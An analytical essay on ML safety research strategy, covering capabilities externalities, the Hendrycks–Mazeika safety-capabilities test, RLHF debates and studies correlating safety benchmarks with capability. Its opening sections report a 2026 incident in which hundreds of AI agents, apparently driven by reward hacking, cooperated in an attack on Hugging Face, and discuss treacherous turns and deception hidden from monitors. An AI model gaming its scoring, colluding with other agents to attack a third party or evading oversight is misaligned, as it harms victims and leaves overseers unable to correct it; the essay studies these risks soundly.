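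Defenders of the continuity argument can say that this motive is familiar. The boat in the racing game also pursued its score over the race, and Hendrycks and colleagues used that example to argue for research on proxy gaming. By 2026 the same kind of failure involved hundreds of capable agents and a real victim. It was also a visible warning, years before any extinction, which fits the expectation in the non-review of how trouble would arrive.

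Critics can accept all this and still object that knowing about a problem doesn't ensure a remedy, since researchers had known about reward hacking for at least ten years and it still drove the attack. The agents' cooperation also counts against plans in which AIs police each other, although about 500 of the 1,200 agents took no part. METR's findings don't show that those 500 objected or would have reported the others.

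The incident doesn't prove either side right about a treacherous turn. Agents that try to understand a scoring system aren't necessarily hiding a long-term plan to take power, and METR had to infer their motives from what they did and wrote. Still, Yudkowsky never claimed that every dangerous problem would appear late, and he roughly estimated that half would appear no later than deception does.

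The incident also fits the Hot Mess paper's caveat better than its headline result. Hundreds of agents worked in the same direction over several days, so their failure was coherent. If OpenAI's scoring of the task gave them all the same reason to misbehave, adding more agents would strengthen the failure instead of averaging it out.

People had time to respond. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, and then acted to contain them. The week's delay was survivable when the agents were mostly trying to find out how they would be scored, but it might not be if a system used that time to prevent people from switching it off.

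## Capabilities externalities: the test the program set itself

Repairing a faulty programming test makes a coding model more useful, and in Jose and Stastny's experiment it also prevented wider misconduct. Many other improvements seem to make systems both more useful and safer. A better image classifier misreads fewer road signs, and a better language model makes fewer factual mistakes. But if everything that makes AI work better counts as safety research, the companies racing to build more powerful systems are already doing it, and the continuity argument would support the work its defenders fear most.

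Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to this view in January 2023. In the interview excerpts published as *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he said that people treat capabilities and alignment as independent directions, but that "they're almost the same thing". He added that progress on capabilities had helped OpenAI make its systems safer. He didn't think ordinary engineering would be enough, though. He expected decades of experience with safe design to carry over, imperfectly, to narrow uses of AI, but called the safety of AGI "really different" because irreversible mistakes were so easy to imagine.

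A commenter on the transcript agreed that faster progress reduces some harms, because a smarter AI is less likely to crash a car, cause a nuclear meltdown by accident or start a war by misreading the situation. But the commenter worried mainly about AI that tries to cause harm. Making AI smarter sooner doesn't reduce that danger, because the weaker systems weren't going to kill anyone anyway. On this view, the danger depends on how safe AI is when it reaches a given level of ability.

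### Externalities and the balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a way to make that comparison in 2022. They point out that an agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. More intelligence helps a model avoid failures, but also helps it do damage or serve a malicious user. They therefore treat any gain in general capabilities as having a mixed effect on safety. Their examples of general capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and making a series of decisions in typical environments.

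Capabilities externalities are gains in general capabilities that safety research causes. The safety-capabilities balance is how far safety has advanced relative to general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to show that their work improves the balance, since a better score on a safety metric doesn't show this by itself.

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues had already described dangers that grow with ability, such as a capable planner hiding its deception from monitors. The 2022 guide draws on a 2002 paper by Bostrom, who argued for differential technological development. He doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could still try to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this to ML, arguing that other researchers will advance general capabilities anyway, so safety researchers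 should work on whatever that progress won't deliver.

### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the test with a chart that plots general capabilities against a safety metric. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores higher on the safety metric and has the same general capabilities as A. Model C improves on both. Someone who saw only the safety metric might give the makers of B and C equal credit.

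Suppose that across existing models, the safety score tends to rise by β points for each extra point of general capability. The differential part of an improvement is then

D = ΔS − β × ΔC

where ΔS is the change in the safety score and ΔC is the change in general capability. The table uses invented figures with β = 0.4, and adds a model D to the three on the original chart.

| Model | General accuracy | Safety score | Score expected from the trend | Differential gain |
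|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| B | 75% | 82% | 78% | 4 points |
| C | 85% | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| D | 85% | 84% | 82% | 2 points |

Model C is only as safe as the trend predicts for a model that accurate. Model D is safer than the trend predicts, so it improves the balance, but it also has an externality of ten points. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask all safety researchers to improve the balance, and suggest that more cautious ones aim for minimal externalities, as in model B. Model D meets the first standard but not the second, stricter one.

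In practice they recommend two measurements:

1. Measure how much the method improves its safety metric, such as a detector's AUROC or a classifier's accuracy under attack.
2. Measure its effect on something that tracks general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or the score an agent earns in Atari video games.

Researchers who report both numbers let readers see whether a new method resembles B or C.

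### The limit of better accuracy on ImageNet

Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the test to anomaly detection by plotting models' ImageNet accuracy against how well they detect anomalies. Among ordinary models, the more accurate ones tend to be better detectors. A team could therefore report progress on anomaly detection after simply training a better classifier.

Raising accuracy alone would not solve anomaly detection. When Hendrycks and Woodside extended the trend line to 100% accuracy, the AUROC reached only about 88%. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC misses about three quarters of anomalies at a false alarm rate of 1%. Some methods on the plot lie above the line, so researchers can improve detection without much change in accuracy.

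The 88% figure depends on extending a straight line beyond the models anyone had built. The line also describes a particular set of models, and new training methods could change its slope. Hendrycks and Woodside mention one method, mixup, which trains a classifier on blends of two images. Developers use it to improve general performance, but it makes anomaly detection worse. The plot's two axes also leave out factors that affect whether anyone will use a detector, such as its computing needs and how hard it is to implement. Still, unlike the table of twelve ticks in the 2021 paper, the plot defines a result that would count against a piece of safety research.

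### What the risk sheet asks

The X-Risk Sheet covers the same ground in words. Questions 9 to 14 concern the balance:

- **Question 9:** How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities?
- **Question 10:** How might it hasten general capabilities or existential risks?
- **Question 11:** Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study?
- **Question 12:** Does it help with general goals, such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning or following clear instructions?
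- **Question 13:** Among people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict this skill?
- **Question 14:** Does it advance safety along with other capabilities, or as a result of advancing them?

Researchers answer the first two in writing and the other four by ticking a box. A tick counts against the work without being decisive.

Question 13 uses people as a rough guide to AI. If clever people are usually good at something, more intelligent models will probably become good at it without help from safety researchers. Honesty does well on this question, since clever people also lie. Hendrycks and Woodside report that forecasting ability isn't strongly related to IQ either, which favours building AI tools to help political leaders forecast events. But question 12 lists general prediction among the goals to avoid, so the same project could pass question 13 and fail question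 12, which is why they call the area tentative.

The sample sheets show how much the form depends on judgement. In three of them, Hendrycks and Mazeika identify a way in which the research might advance general capabilities and then leave the box for question 12 empty:

| Work | Possible externality | Reason for leaving the box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Related research improved the overall performance of language models | A one-off gain, and not part of the paper |
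| Jiminy Cricket | The team made a popular software library generate text faster | Other tools already gave similar speedups |
| Outlier Exposure | Better detectors might help models choose which examples to learn from | Little crossover so far |

Each reason is plausible. But Hendrycks and Mazeika co-authored both the Jiminy Cricket and Outlier Exposure papers, so they had an interest in a favourable answer, as does any researcher who fills in the form. None of the three sheets gives a measured effect on general capabilities, although the guide's procedure calls for one. The adversarial training sheet also shows that measurement can miss effects outside the settings a team tests. The paper's experiments were on images, but the externality appeared in language models.

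### The program's verdicts on its own research

In their fifth post, Hendrycks and Woodside ask how much general progress would help with each research problem, and how much progress on that problem would advance general capabilities. The table gives their answers for the four areas.

| Area | Does general progress help? | Does the research advance general capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Barely | Almost never for images, where adversarial training sharply reduces accuracy. Attacks written by people do seem to improve text models. |
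| Anomaly detection | Somewhat, but perfect accuracy would not come close to solving it | Largely avoided, because most researchers work with a fixed model |
| Calibration | Some advances help and others harm | Not by default, since many methods leave the model's accuracy unchanged |
| Honesty | Little evidence that it does, and lying may become more workable | Easy to avoid, though lie detection could uncover knowledge that developers then exploit |

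These favourable verdicts are probably right for most of the methods. But Hendrycks and Woodside were reporting their view of the literature, and they gave ImageNet-style measurements only for anomaly detection.

The exception for text matters because people now worry mostly about language models. Redwood's classifier, which learned from attacks that contractors wrote, falls under that exception. Hendrycks, posting as Dan H on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied the test to it. He argued that it should be compared with earlier research on text models at Meta and elsewhere, in which people also searched for examples that fool a model. He hadn't seen any experiment showing that this kind of research could avoid large externalities or make differential progress.

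His comment shows that the test could count against a project that shared the program's aims. It also exposes a difficulty for the program, because work on text attacks is closer than image research to the systems people fear, but its externalities are harder to rule out. Image research passes the test easily, but its relevance to learned objectives is doubtful.

### What the test excludes

The test rules out improving a model's accuracy and calling the result truthfulness. It also rules out the much larger body of research on teaching models what users like.

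Companies had collected such preferences for years to improve search engines, advertising, recommendations and machine translation. Researchers later used them, through a reward model, to train language models on tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many of its developers regard it as alignment research because it makes a model do more of what people want.

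Hendrycks and Mazeika object that "users prefer smarter models". People asked to choose the better of two summaries tend to pick the one from a model that understood the text. A reward model trained on their choices therefore rewards understanding, and the model trained with it moves along both axes at once, like model C. The durable values the program prefers to teach, such as friendship, add little to a model's general skill.

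Even with this alternative, a team could easily end up building a better general predictor, because a model that judges actions by their consequences needs to predict them. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore tell researchers to use whatever predictive ability models already have. Similarly, when teaching AI systems to cooperate, they would rather give agents a disposition to help others than train them to win more in cooperative games, because that training might improve the agents' planning.

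Some excluded work improves safety metrics. Pretraining on broad data and self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, both make models more robust and better at expressing uncertainty. Hendrycks was the lead author of a paper on each method's effects. Under the 2022 test, these gains don't count in favour of more pretraining research, because developers were going to pursue it anyway to improve performance.

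### The effect of safety on sales

A safety method can hasten the arrival of dangerous AI without making any model more intelligent, because customers buy systems they trust. Hendrycks and Woodside concede this, but they consider the effect very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. They also think that worrying about it too much would rule out almost anything. For example, talking publicly about extinction might attract investment to AI, but they don't conclude that people should keep quiet about it.

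The commenter on the Altman transcript, whom another participant credits with early work on human feedback, thought the effect was larger. Unreliability stops companies from using ML in many applications, so any robustness method that works in practice makes ML products more valuable. Confident false statements were also a major obstacle for Google and others. Altman's interviewer mentioned that Google had told employees its system was too imperfect to release and could harm the company's reputation.

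A defender of the program answered that commercial value differs from general capability. Accuracy on ImageNet counts as a general capability in computer vision because it predicts success on many other tasks. Adversarial robustness predicts little about performance on other tasks, and improving it lowers ImageNet accuracy. By this definition, making a classifier more robust can increase its commercial value without increasing its general capability.

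The distinction makes externalities measurable, but the measurement leaves out deployment. Critch worried that companies would use robustness research to deploy AI sooner. An inexpensive defence that left accuracy unchanged would look exactly like model B on the chart, even if it led many hospitals and armies to buy AI systems. Judging whether that effect is small requires evidence about what companies do, which the program's test doesn't collect.

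### Whether the rule discards too much

Some research improves safety a great deal and capabilities a little. The commenter would take ten units of safety with one unit of capabilities over one unit of safety with none, and proposed to judge a project by

Value = safety progress − X × acceleration

where X is the harm done by a unit of acceleration, measured in units of safety. The first project is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the first is better unless X is more than 9. A researcher who tried to get the highest ratio of safety to capabilities would choose the second project whatever X was, because one divided by zero has no limit.

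The defender agreed that the ratio shouldn't be used to choose projects, but drew the opposite lesson, that researchers should follow a simple rule to keep externalities minimal. Researchers are uncertain about the consequences of their work, have strong incentives to believe that whatever they want to build is good for safety, and work for employers who are competing to build more capable models. If everyone may accept an externality when the benefit seems large enough, many will decide that it is. A simple rule is harder to bend, which matters more as the number of safety researchers grows.

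The two also disagreed about how much harm safety research does. The commenter guessed that if 10% of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up AI by less than 1%. Even an extra 10% of researchers working directly on capabilities might add only 3%, because they would get in each other's way and progress depends so much on computing power. If dangerous systems would otherwise arrive in ten years, a 1% speedup brings them forward by about five weeks, and a 3% speedup by about three and a half months. A method that made those systems appreciably safer would easily justify having them arrive five weeks sooner.

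These were rough guesses, as the commenter said, and they describe an average. The defender pointed to InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, which a team working on alignment at OpenAI had built using human feedback. In the defender's view, this made ChatGPT arrive considerably sooner, which made Google more competitive and drew billions of dollars into the race to build AGI. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves argue that a few projects account for most of the impact of research. If the same is true of externalities, we can learn little from the average about the projects that matter most.

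The commenter blamed OpenAI's free public release of ChatGPT more than the research. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research without attracting attention. Altman's account partly supports this. He said developers could use the underlying model for about ten months before ChatGPT came out, and that he had expected one of them to build something like it. But another commenter recalled that OpenAI had long forbidden most of the interesting uses of chatbots, which may be why nobody did.

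Some people argue more boldly for accepting externalities, saying that safety researchers need highly capable models to study their dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important problems don't require them, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build the models. The commenter was closer to them on this point, since most of the easy discoveries about a new model can still be made a year later. Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject the argument that a team with good motives should race to build strong AI first. They doubt anyone could reliably keep a lead, and think even a team that could might do more good by spending the money on safety.

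### Where safety ends and capability begins

All of this assumes that people can tell the two kinds of progress apart. The commenter complained that safety researchers used "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term. Question 12 is open to the same complaint, because its list of general goals includes helpfulness and following clear instructions. A person who wants AI to do what people ask could reasonably count both as alignment.

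Under the defender's answer, a subject counts as safety research only while progress on it doesn't also advance general capabilities. If adversarial robustness turned out to be the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, for example, capabilities researchers would move into the field in large numbers, and safety researchers should leave it for something else.

This is a sensible way to choose what to work on, but any verdict could change, including the one on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The defender considered the area reliably beneficial and couldn't name any leading model that owed its improved accuracy to interpretability research. Another participant expected the field to inspire better model designs, and cited a recent paper as an early example. If that happened, interpretability would have a capabilities externality but would still be just as useful for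 finding deception. Researchers following a strict rule would have to abandon it, while those using the commenter's formula would compare the two effects.

The two sides agree more than the argument suggests. The commenter wanted to know how safe AI is at a given level of ability, which is what the vertical distance from the trend line on the ImageNet plot measures. Both sides could accept a method that raises the line, but they differ over how much increase in ability, or movement along the line, they would tolerate in return.

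### Whether anyone else would do the work

The continuity argument also depends on the premise that nobody else would do the research in time. This premise is harder to defend when the research is useful today, because the usefulness that persuades ML researchers to take up a problem also gives companies a reason to pay for the solution.

RLHF is the most disputed case. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano defended his decision to work on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought it was hard to make progress on more difficult alignment problems before anyone had put basic solutions into practice. He also thought most people would not be persuaded to work on a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody had yet built a system that used it, especially while models were misbehaving in more mundane ways. This is a version of the continuity argument, applied to research that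 Hendrycks and Mazeika's test excludes. But Christiano didn't think all such research was good, and he warned against equating progress on RLHF with progress on alignment.

A commenter on the post disputed that RLHF depended on people who cared about alignment. The commenter believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have done "this or something else equally good" because he already specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Schulman also co-wrote the 2021 program paper with three others, so one person could be interested in both safety and products.

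If somebody else would soon have developed RLHF, its early researchers did less to speed up AI than their critics say. But they also did less to make AI safe, so a defender who uses this argument can't give them full credit for RLHF's safety benefits. If a method would have appeared two years later without its researchers, they are responsible for two years of its benefits and two years of its externalities.

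Hendrycks and Mazeika have a general answer. They expect markets to neglect rare events, harm to people outside the transaction, dangers far in the future and subjects that don't seem respectable. Suppose, for example, that an AI system has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, mostly to outsiders. Prevention is worth up to $100 million a year to society. But if the company that runs the system is worth $10 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year, and it has a financial reason to spend about 1% of what prevention is worth.

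This answer is strongest for research that helps least with everyday reliability. The program's own ratings of neglect, where three dots mean the most neglected, show something similar:

| Area | Neglect | Who was working on it in 2022 | What they neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | • | Numerous researchers | Larger systems, and unforeseen attacks with large budgets |
| Calibration | • | Several times as many people as anomaly detection | Calibration under attack |
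| Anomaly detection | •• | Many researchers, after years of community building | Text, and anomalies designed to escape detection |
| Honesty | ••• | A new area with few researchers | Most of the problem |

Calibration is useful to almost anyone who relies on a forecast, and many researchers already worked on it. Hendrycks and Woodside expected honesty to become less neglected soon because the idea appealed to ML researchers. ML for cyberdefence doesn't fit the pattern as well. Companies already buy protection against hackers, yet Hendrycks and Woodside gave the area three dots for neglectedness, explaining that security researchers lacked computing power.

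Commercial demand doesn't guarantee success either. Hendrycks and Woodside observe that Tesla had used petabytes of task-specific data to try to make its driving software robust and still hadn't succeeded. Three years later, Ren and colleagues found that leading commercial models had far more factual knowledge than smaller ones but still lied readily under pressure. Companies had good reasons to fix both failures. More revenue from customers might have funded further attempts at the same methods, so a safety researcher could still contribute by trying a different one.

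The best opportunities for someone who fears extinction are therefore in the right-hand column of the table. An ordinary forecasting company has little reason to pay for calibration that holds up against an intelligent attacker, and few businesses have yet encountered an anomaly that an AI system designed to escape notice. There is a stronger case that nobody else would do this work in time, but it also has less of the immediate usefulness that first helped the program appeal to ML researchers.

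## What happened when safety benchmarks were measured against capabilities

In 2022 researchers could answer the program's questions about externalities mostly by explaining why their work wasn't capabilities research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked such explanations against data by calculating how strongly existing safety benchmarks correlated with general capability. About half correlated strongly. Hendrycks supplied the idea and decided how to present the results. Richard Ren, the lead author, later led the MASK study.

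Safetywashing means presenting capability gains as safety gains, deliberately or not. Ren and colleagues describe three ways it happens. People may count a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it, a company may present its work as safety research to look responsible, or an applicant may do so to get money from a funder that cares about safety. NSF had tried to exclude such work in its 2023 call for proposals.

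### How the measure works

Ren and colleagues tested 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. Their method has five steps:

1. Run every model on twelve capability benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).
2. Rescale the scores on each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because its scores are more spread out.
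3. Find the weighted combination of the twelve that separates the models most, known as the first principal component. Each model's combined score is its capabilities score.
4. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scores where necessary so that higher means safer.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

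In symbols, the capabilities score of model i is

cᵢ = Σ wⱼ zᵢⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is its rescaled score on benchmark j and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight. This one number captured 78.3% of the variance in scores among base models and 70.8% among chat models. The chat models ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on ImageNet instead.

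Comparing safety benchmark scores with the computing power used to train each model usually gave similar results. This matters because a company can buy more computing power without doing any safety research.

Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 78.7% means a rank correlation of 0.787. They count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, they report an average correlation of 67.5% among capability benchmarks, and a correlation of 81.5% between scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

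The 67.5% figure makes safety benchmarks look slightly more like capability benchmarks than they are. It comes from comparing individual benchmarks in pairs, whereas the study compares each safety benchmark with the less noisy combined score. The twelve capability benchmarks correlate with the combined score at about 83% on average, though this is somewhat inflated because each benchmark is part of that score.

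### Results for the four research areas

MT-Bench, on which a language model rates conversations by standards meant to match human preferences, had a capabilities correlation of 78.7% among chat models. The correlation for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was 62.1%, about the same as for the MATH benchmark of competition problems. These results support Hendrycks and Mazeika's earlier objection that training on user preferences mostly makes models smarter.

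The table gives the results for robustness, calibration, honesty and anomaly detection. The language results are for chat models. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse.

| Area | Benchmark or metric | Correlation | Low enough to pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, text | ANLI: questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% | No |
| | AdvGLUE: typos, swapped words and rewritten sentences | 65.5% | No |
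| | AdvGLUE++: stronger word changes | 45.8% | Narrowly fails |
| | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | Yes |
| | Jailbreaks written by a language model | −42.8% | Yes |
| | Jailbreaks found by optimising a string of text | −28.4% | Yes |
| Robustness, images | ImageNet-A: unaltered but difficult photographs | 97.9% | No |
| | Small, deliberate pixel changes | −41.8% | Yes |
| Calibration | Brier score, text and images | 95.5% and 98.5% | No |
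| | RMS calibration error, text and images | 20.1% and 15.2% | Yes |
| Honesty | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% | No |
| | Sycophancy: repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | Yes |
| Anomaly detection | Not tested | – | – |

Results were mixed within each of the three tested areas. The study left out anomaly detection, transparency and trojans because they lacked well-established benchmarks, so the program's evidence on anomaly detection is still the 2022 plot of detectors against ImageNet accuracy.

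The results for text robustness depend partly on the age of the attacks. AdvGLUE uses changes designed to fool BERT and RoBERTa, two much older models. The ordinary versions of the same tasks had a capabilities correlation of 61.7%, so adding the attacks barely changed the correlation. The same problem applies to Redwood's classifier, since a passage built to fool one model may not fool a better one. The jailbreaks were also developed on other models, but more capable chat models were still slightly worse at resisting them.

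Whether a calibration measure passes depends on the metric. The Brier score fails because it also rewards accuracy, while the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, a close relative of the expected calibration error, passes. For calibration, Ren and colleagues compared scores with accuracy on the same dataset, not with the capabilities score. They say the results barely changed with other datasets. But the correlation for RMS calibration error was 20.1% on MMLU, 38.6% on medical questions and 47.9% on questions about everyday physical tasks, the last of which is above their own limit. The correlations fell to between −8.2% and 31.0% after temperature tuning, a standard correction to models' confidence. RMS calibration error is clearly a better measure than the Brier score, but it is less independent of accuracy than the figure in the table suggests.

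TruthfulQA's correlation with capabilities also depended on the scoring, and was weak mainly when models could score well with uninformative answers. When models wrote their own answers, the correlation was 32.8% if answers only had to be truthful, a standard that "I have no comment" met. It rose to 72.9% if answers also had to be informative.

The strongest negative results came from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It rates models as safer the less they know, and its correlations with capabilities were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. This is almost inevitable, since a model that knows more biology usually knows more dangerous biology too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point more generally, saying that GPT-5 may count as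 less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't. A benchmark can therefore pass the correlation test even when its scores show that models are becoming more dangerous.

Hendrycks was the lead author of the papers behind two benchmarks that failed, ImageNet-A and ETHICS, and a co-author of WMDP, which passed. ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, had a correlation of 82.2% with capabilities. The failures make it less likely that he and his colleagues chose a method to favour their own work.

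### What a high correlation means for the continuity argument

A benchmark whose scores rise with capability may measure something valuable. If a hospital replaces its chatbot with a larger model that repeats fewer medical myths, its patients benefit, and a higher TruthfulQA score may reflect that. But the higher score is not evidence of progress on safety beyond what the larger model would have brought anyway.

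Yudkowsky and Soares attack the continuity argument because they doubt that present remedies will work on far more capable systems. A high correlation between safety benchmark scores and capabilities weakens a different premise, since it suggests that companies will produce the remedy without safety researchers as they make models more capable. Ren and colleagues conclude that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and closely tracks capability, safety researchers should probably work on something else.

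A high correlation can also result from successful safety research. Suppose somebody invents a defence against jailbreaks that works better on more capable models, and every company adopts it. Resistance to jailbreaks would then rise with capability, and a benchmark that once passed the test would fail it. Ren and colleagues accept this. They want people to judge new techniques partly by whether they make safety improve with scale, and to move on once a technique has done so. So the correlation alone doesn't show whether safety researchers solved a problem or were never needed for it.

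A low or negative correlation between a safety benchmark and capabilities gives the continuity argument some support, because it suggests that general progress won't fix the problem. Sycophancy got worse as models improved, so it needs specific work. But the correlation doesn't show that sycophancy and a treacherous turn have a common cause, or that fixing one would help with the other. It covers only existing models, none of which could take over.

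The study also undercuts the written explanations that the 2022 risk sheets asked for. For each disputed area, Ren and colleagues print Hendrycks's lists of arguments for and against working on it, and call them "dubious intuitive arguments". The list for robustness includes Hendrycks and Mazeika's main reason for studying it, which was that neural-network proxies for human values must withstand optimisation.

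Ren and colleagues object to using such arguments to predict which benchmarks will correlate with capability, though they don't claim that this argument is false. Much the same reasoning supports testing models on ANLI and on jailbreaks, but ANLI scores had an 81.5% correlation with capability, while the correlations for jailbreak tests were negative. They found that tests of moral knowledge seemed to correlate with capability while tests of moral behaviour didn't, but warned readers never to rely on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

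The study's conclusion goes further, calling alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research" and arguing for empirical measurement in its place. But measurement can't fully replace theory. Someone still has to argue that a benchmark captures a property that matters for catastrophe before we can use its correlation with capabilities to decide whether to work on it. The case connecting image classifiers to extinction risk still rests on a verbal argument about proxies, which the study doesn't test.

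### A real improvement that the correlation misses

The capabilities correlation describes a benchmark and the models tested on it. It doesn't measure what a particular piece of research achieved. Suppose five models have the scores below, and a team finds a safety method that adds 12 points to any model without changing its capability.

| Model | Capability | Safety before | Safety if all five use the method | Safety if only model 2 uses it |
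|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 62 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 55 | 67 | 67 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| 4 | 40 | 65 | 77 | 65 |
| 5 | 50 | 70 | 82 | 70 |
| Rank correlation with capability | | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The five models start in the same order on safety as on capability, so the correlation is 100%. When all five use the method, every model becomes safer at the same level of capability, which meets the program's goal of differential progress. But the order doesn't change, so the correlation stays at 100% and the benchmark still looks unsuitable for safety research. Even if only model 2 uses the method and overtakes two better models, the correlation is 70%, far above the limit of 40%.

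The correlation also ignores how steeply safety rises. If the five safety scores were 50.0, 50.1, 50.2, 50.3 and 50.4, the correlation would again be 100%, though no realistic gain in capability would solve the problem. Ren and colleagues recognise this and say a benchmark is most open to safetywashing when both the correlation and the slope are high. If the trend held for anomaly detectors, for example, they would miss many anomalies even at perfect ImageNet accuracy.

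The chart in the 2022 guide is therefore more useful for judging a method, because it shows how far the method lifts a model above the trend line, whereas the 2024 measure shows how closely models follow the line. A researcher can get most of the chart's benefit by testing the same model with and without the method. Ren and colleagues agree that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, though it is misleading for comparing different models.

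Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons. In early work on corrupted images, for example, Hendrycks and a co-author proposed metrics that controlled for general performance, but later researchers moved towards evaluations that correlated with it. Researchers who study unfamiliar inputs commonly hold the model constant, but Ren and colleagues expect pressure to abandon this practice wherever a popular benchmark rises with capability, because training a better model is then the simplest way to raise the score. This is a good reason to be wary of such a benchmark as a public target, but not to dismiss a careful experiment that uses it.

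Ren and colleagues also warn against treating a low correlation with capabilities as proof that a safety benchmark is good. Safety scores assigned by coin toss would have a correlation near zero. Incompetence can also produce a low correlation. AgentHarm, a later benchmark that tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks, scores how much of the task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks safer than one that succeeds.

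### How much depends on the models tested

A correlation calculated from 26 models is imprecise. If the models were independent, an observed correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0% to 70%. Eight of the 26 chat models came from the Qwen-1.5 family, so the models weren't independent and the real uncertainty is probably greater. The imprecision matters little for ImageNet-A, at 97.9%, but it makes the verdict on AdvGLUE++, at 45.8%, close to arbitrary.

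Ren and colleagues write that their analysis generally doesn't change markedly when they use base models. That is true of most of the capability-like benchmarks, such as MT-Bench and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), but their appendix contains several large differences:

| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, written answers judged only for truth | 74.7% | 32.8% |
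| IFEval: obeying checkable instructions, such as a word limit | 16.6% | 57.8% |
| BBQ: avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | 30.8% | −37.3% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −79.2% | −31.4% |

The written version of TruthfulQA passes for chat models and fails for base models, while IFEval does the reverse. The jailbreak results are easier to explain, because base models aren't trained to refuse requests, so a more capable one is mostly just better at doing what the attacker wants.

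In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the independent researchers Wang, Han and colleagues give a clearer warning about small samples. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each is safe. The share of safe records that models correctly recognised had a rank correlation of 0.85 with MMLU across the first nine models, but 0.16 across twenty. By the standards of the 2024 study, it would have failed with nine models and passed with twenty.

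They nearly made a similar mistake with seven models. The ones that did best at recognising safe records tended to do worst on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a tradeoff. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

The choice of metric mattered as much as it had for calibration. On the full set, accuracy at recognising safe records had almost no relation to MMLU scores, but balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with them. R-Judge's headline score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76. F1 also has a worse flaw, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, without being able to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

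### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

All the models in the 2024 study are now old, so its exact percentages describe a past generation. Its highest-scoring chat model was Mixtral 8x22B, and GPT-4o was already clearly ahead of the open models in a separate calculation. Later research supports some of the study's general findings.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made the broadest later comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and removed eight that barely separated the models or depended too much on answer format. With the remaining 48, they tested whether benchmarks said to measure the same thing rank models in a similar order.

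Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly correlated with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same label. Some of these correlations were negative, meaning that more capable models tended to rank lower on safety. Benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) were exceptions. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, so a developer could raise a model's refusal score simply by making it more cautious.

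Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after, and report that their findings held for both groups. This is the best evidence that the problem persisted in models newer than those in the original study. It confirms the general pattern but doesn't show that any particular benchmark kept its earlier correlation with capabilities.

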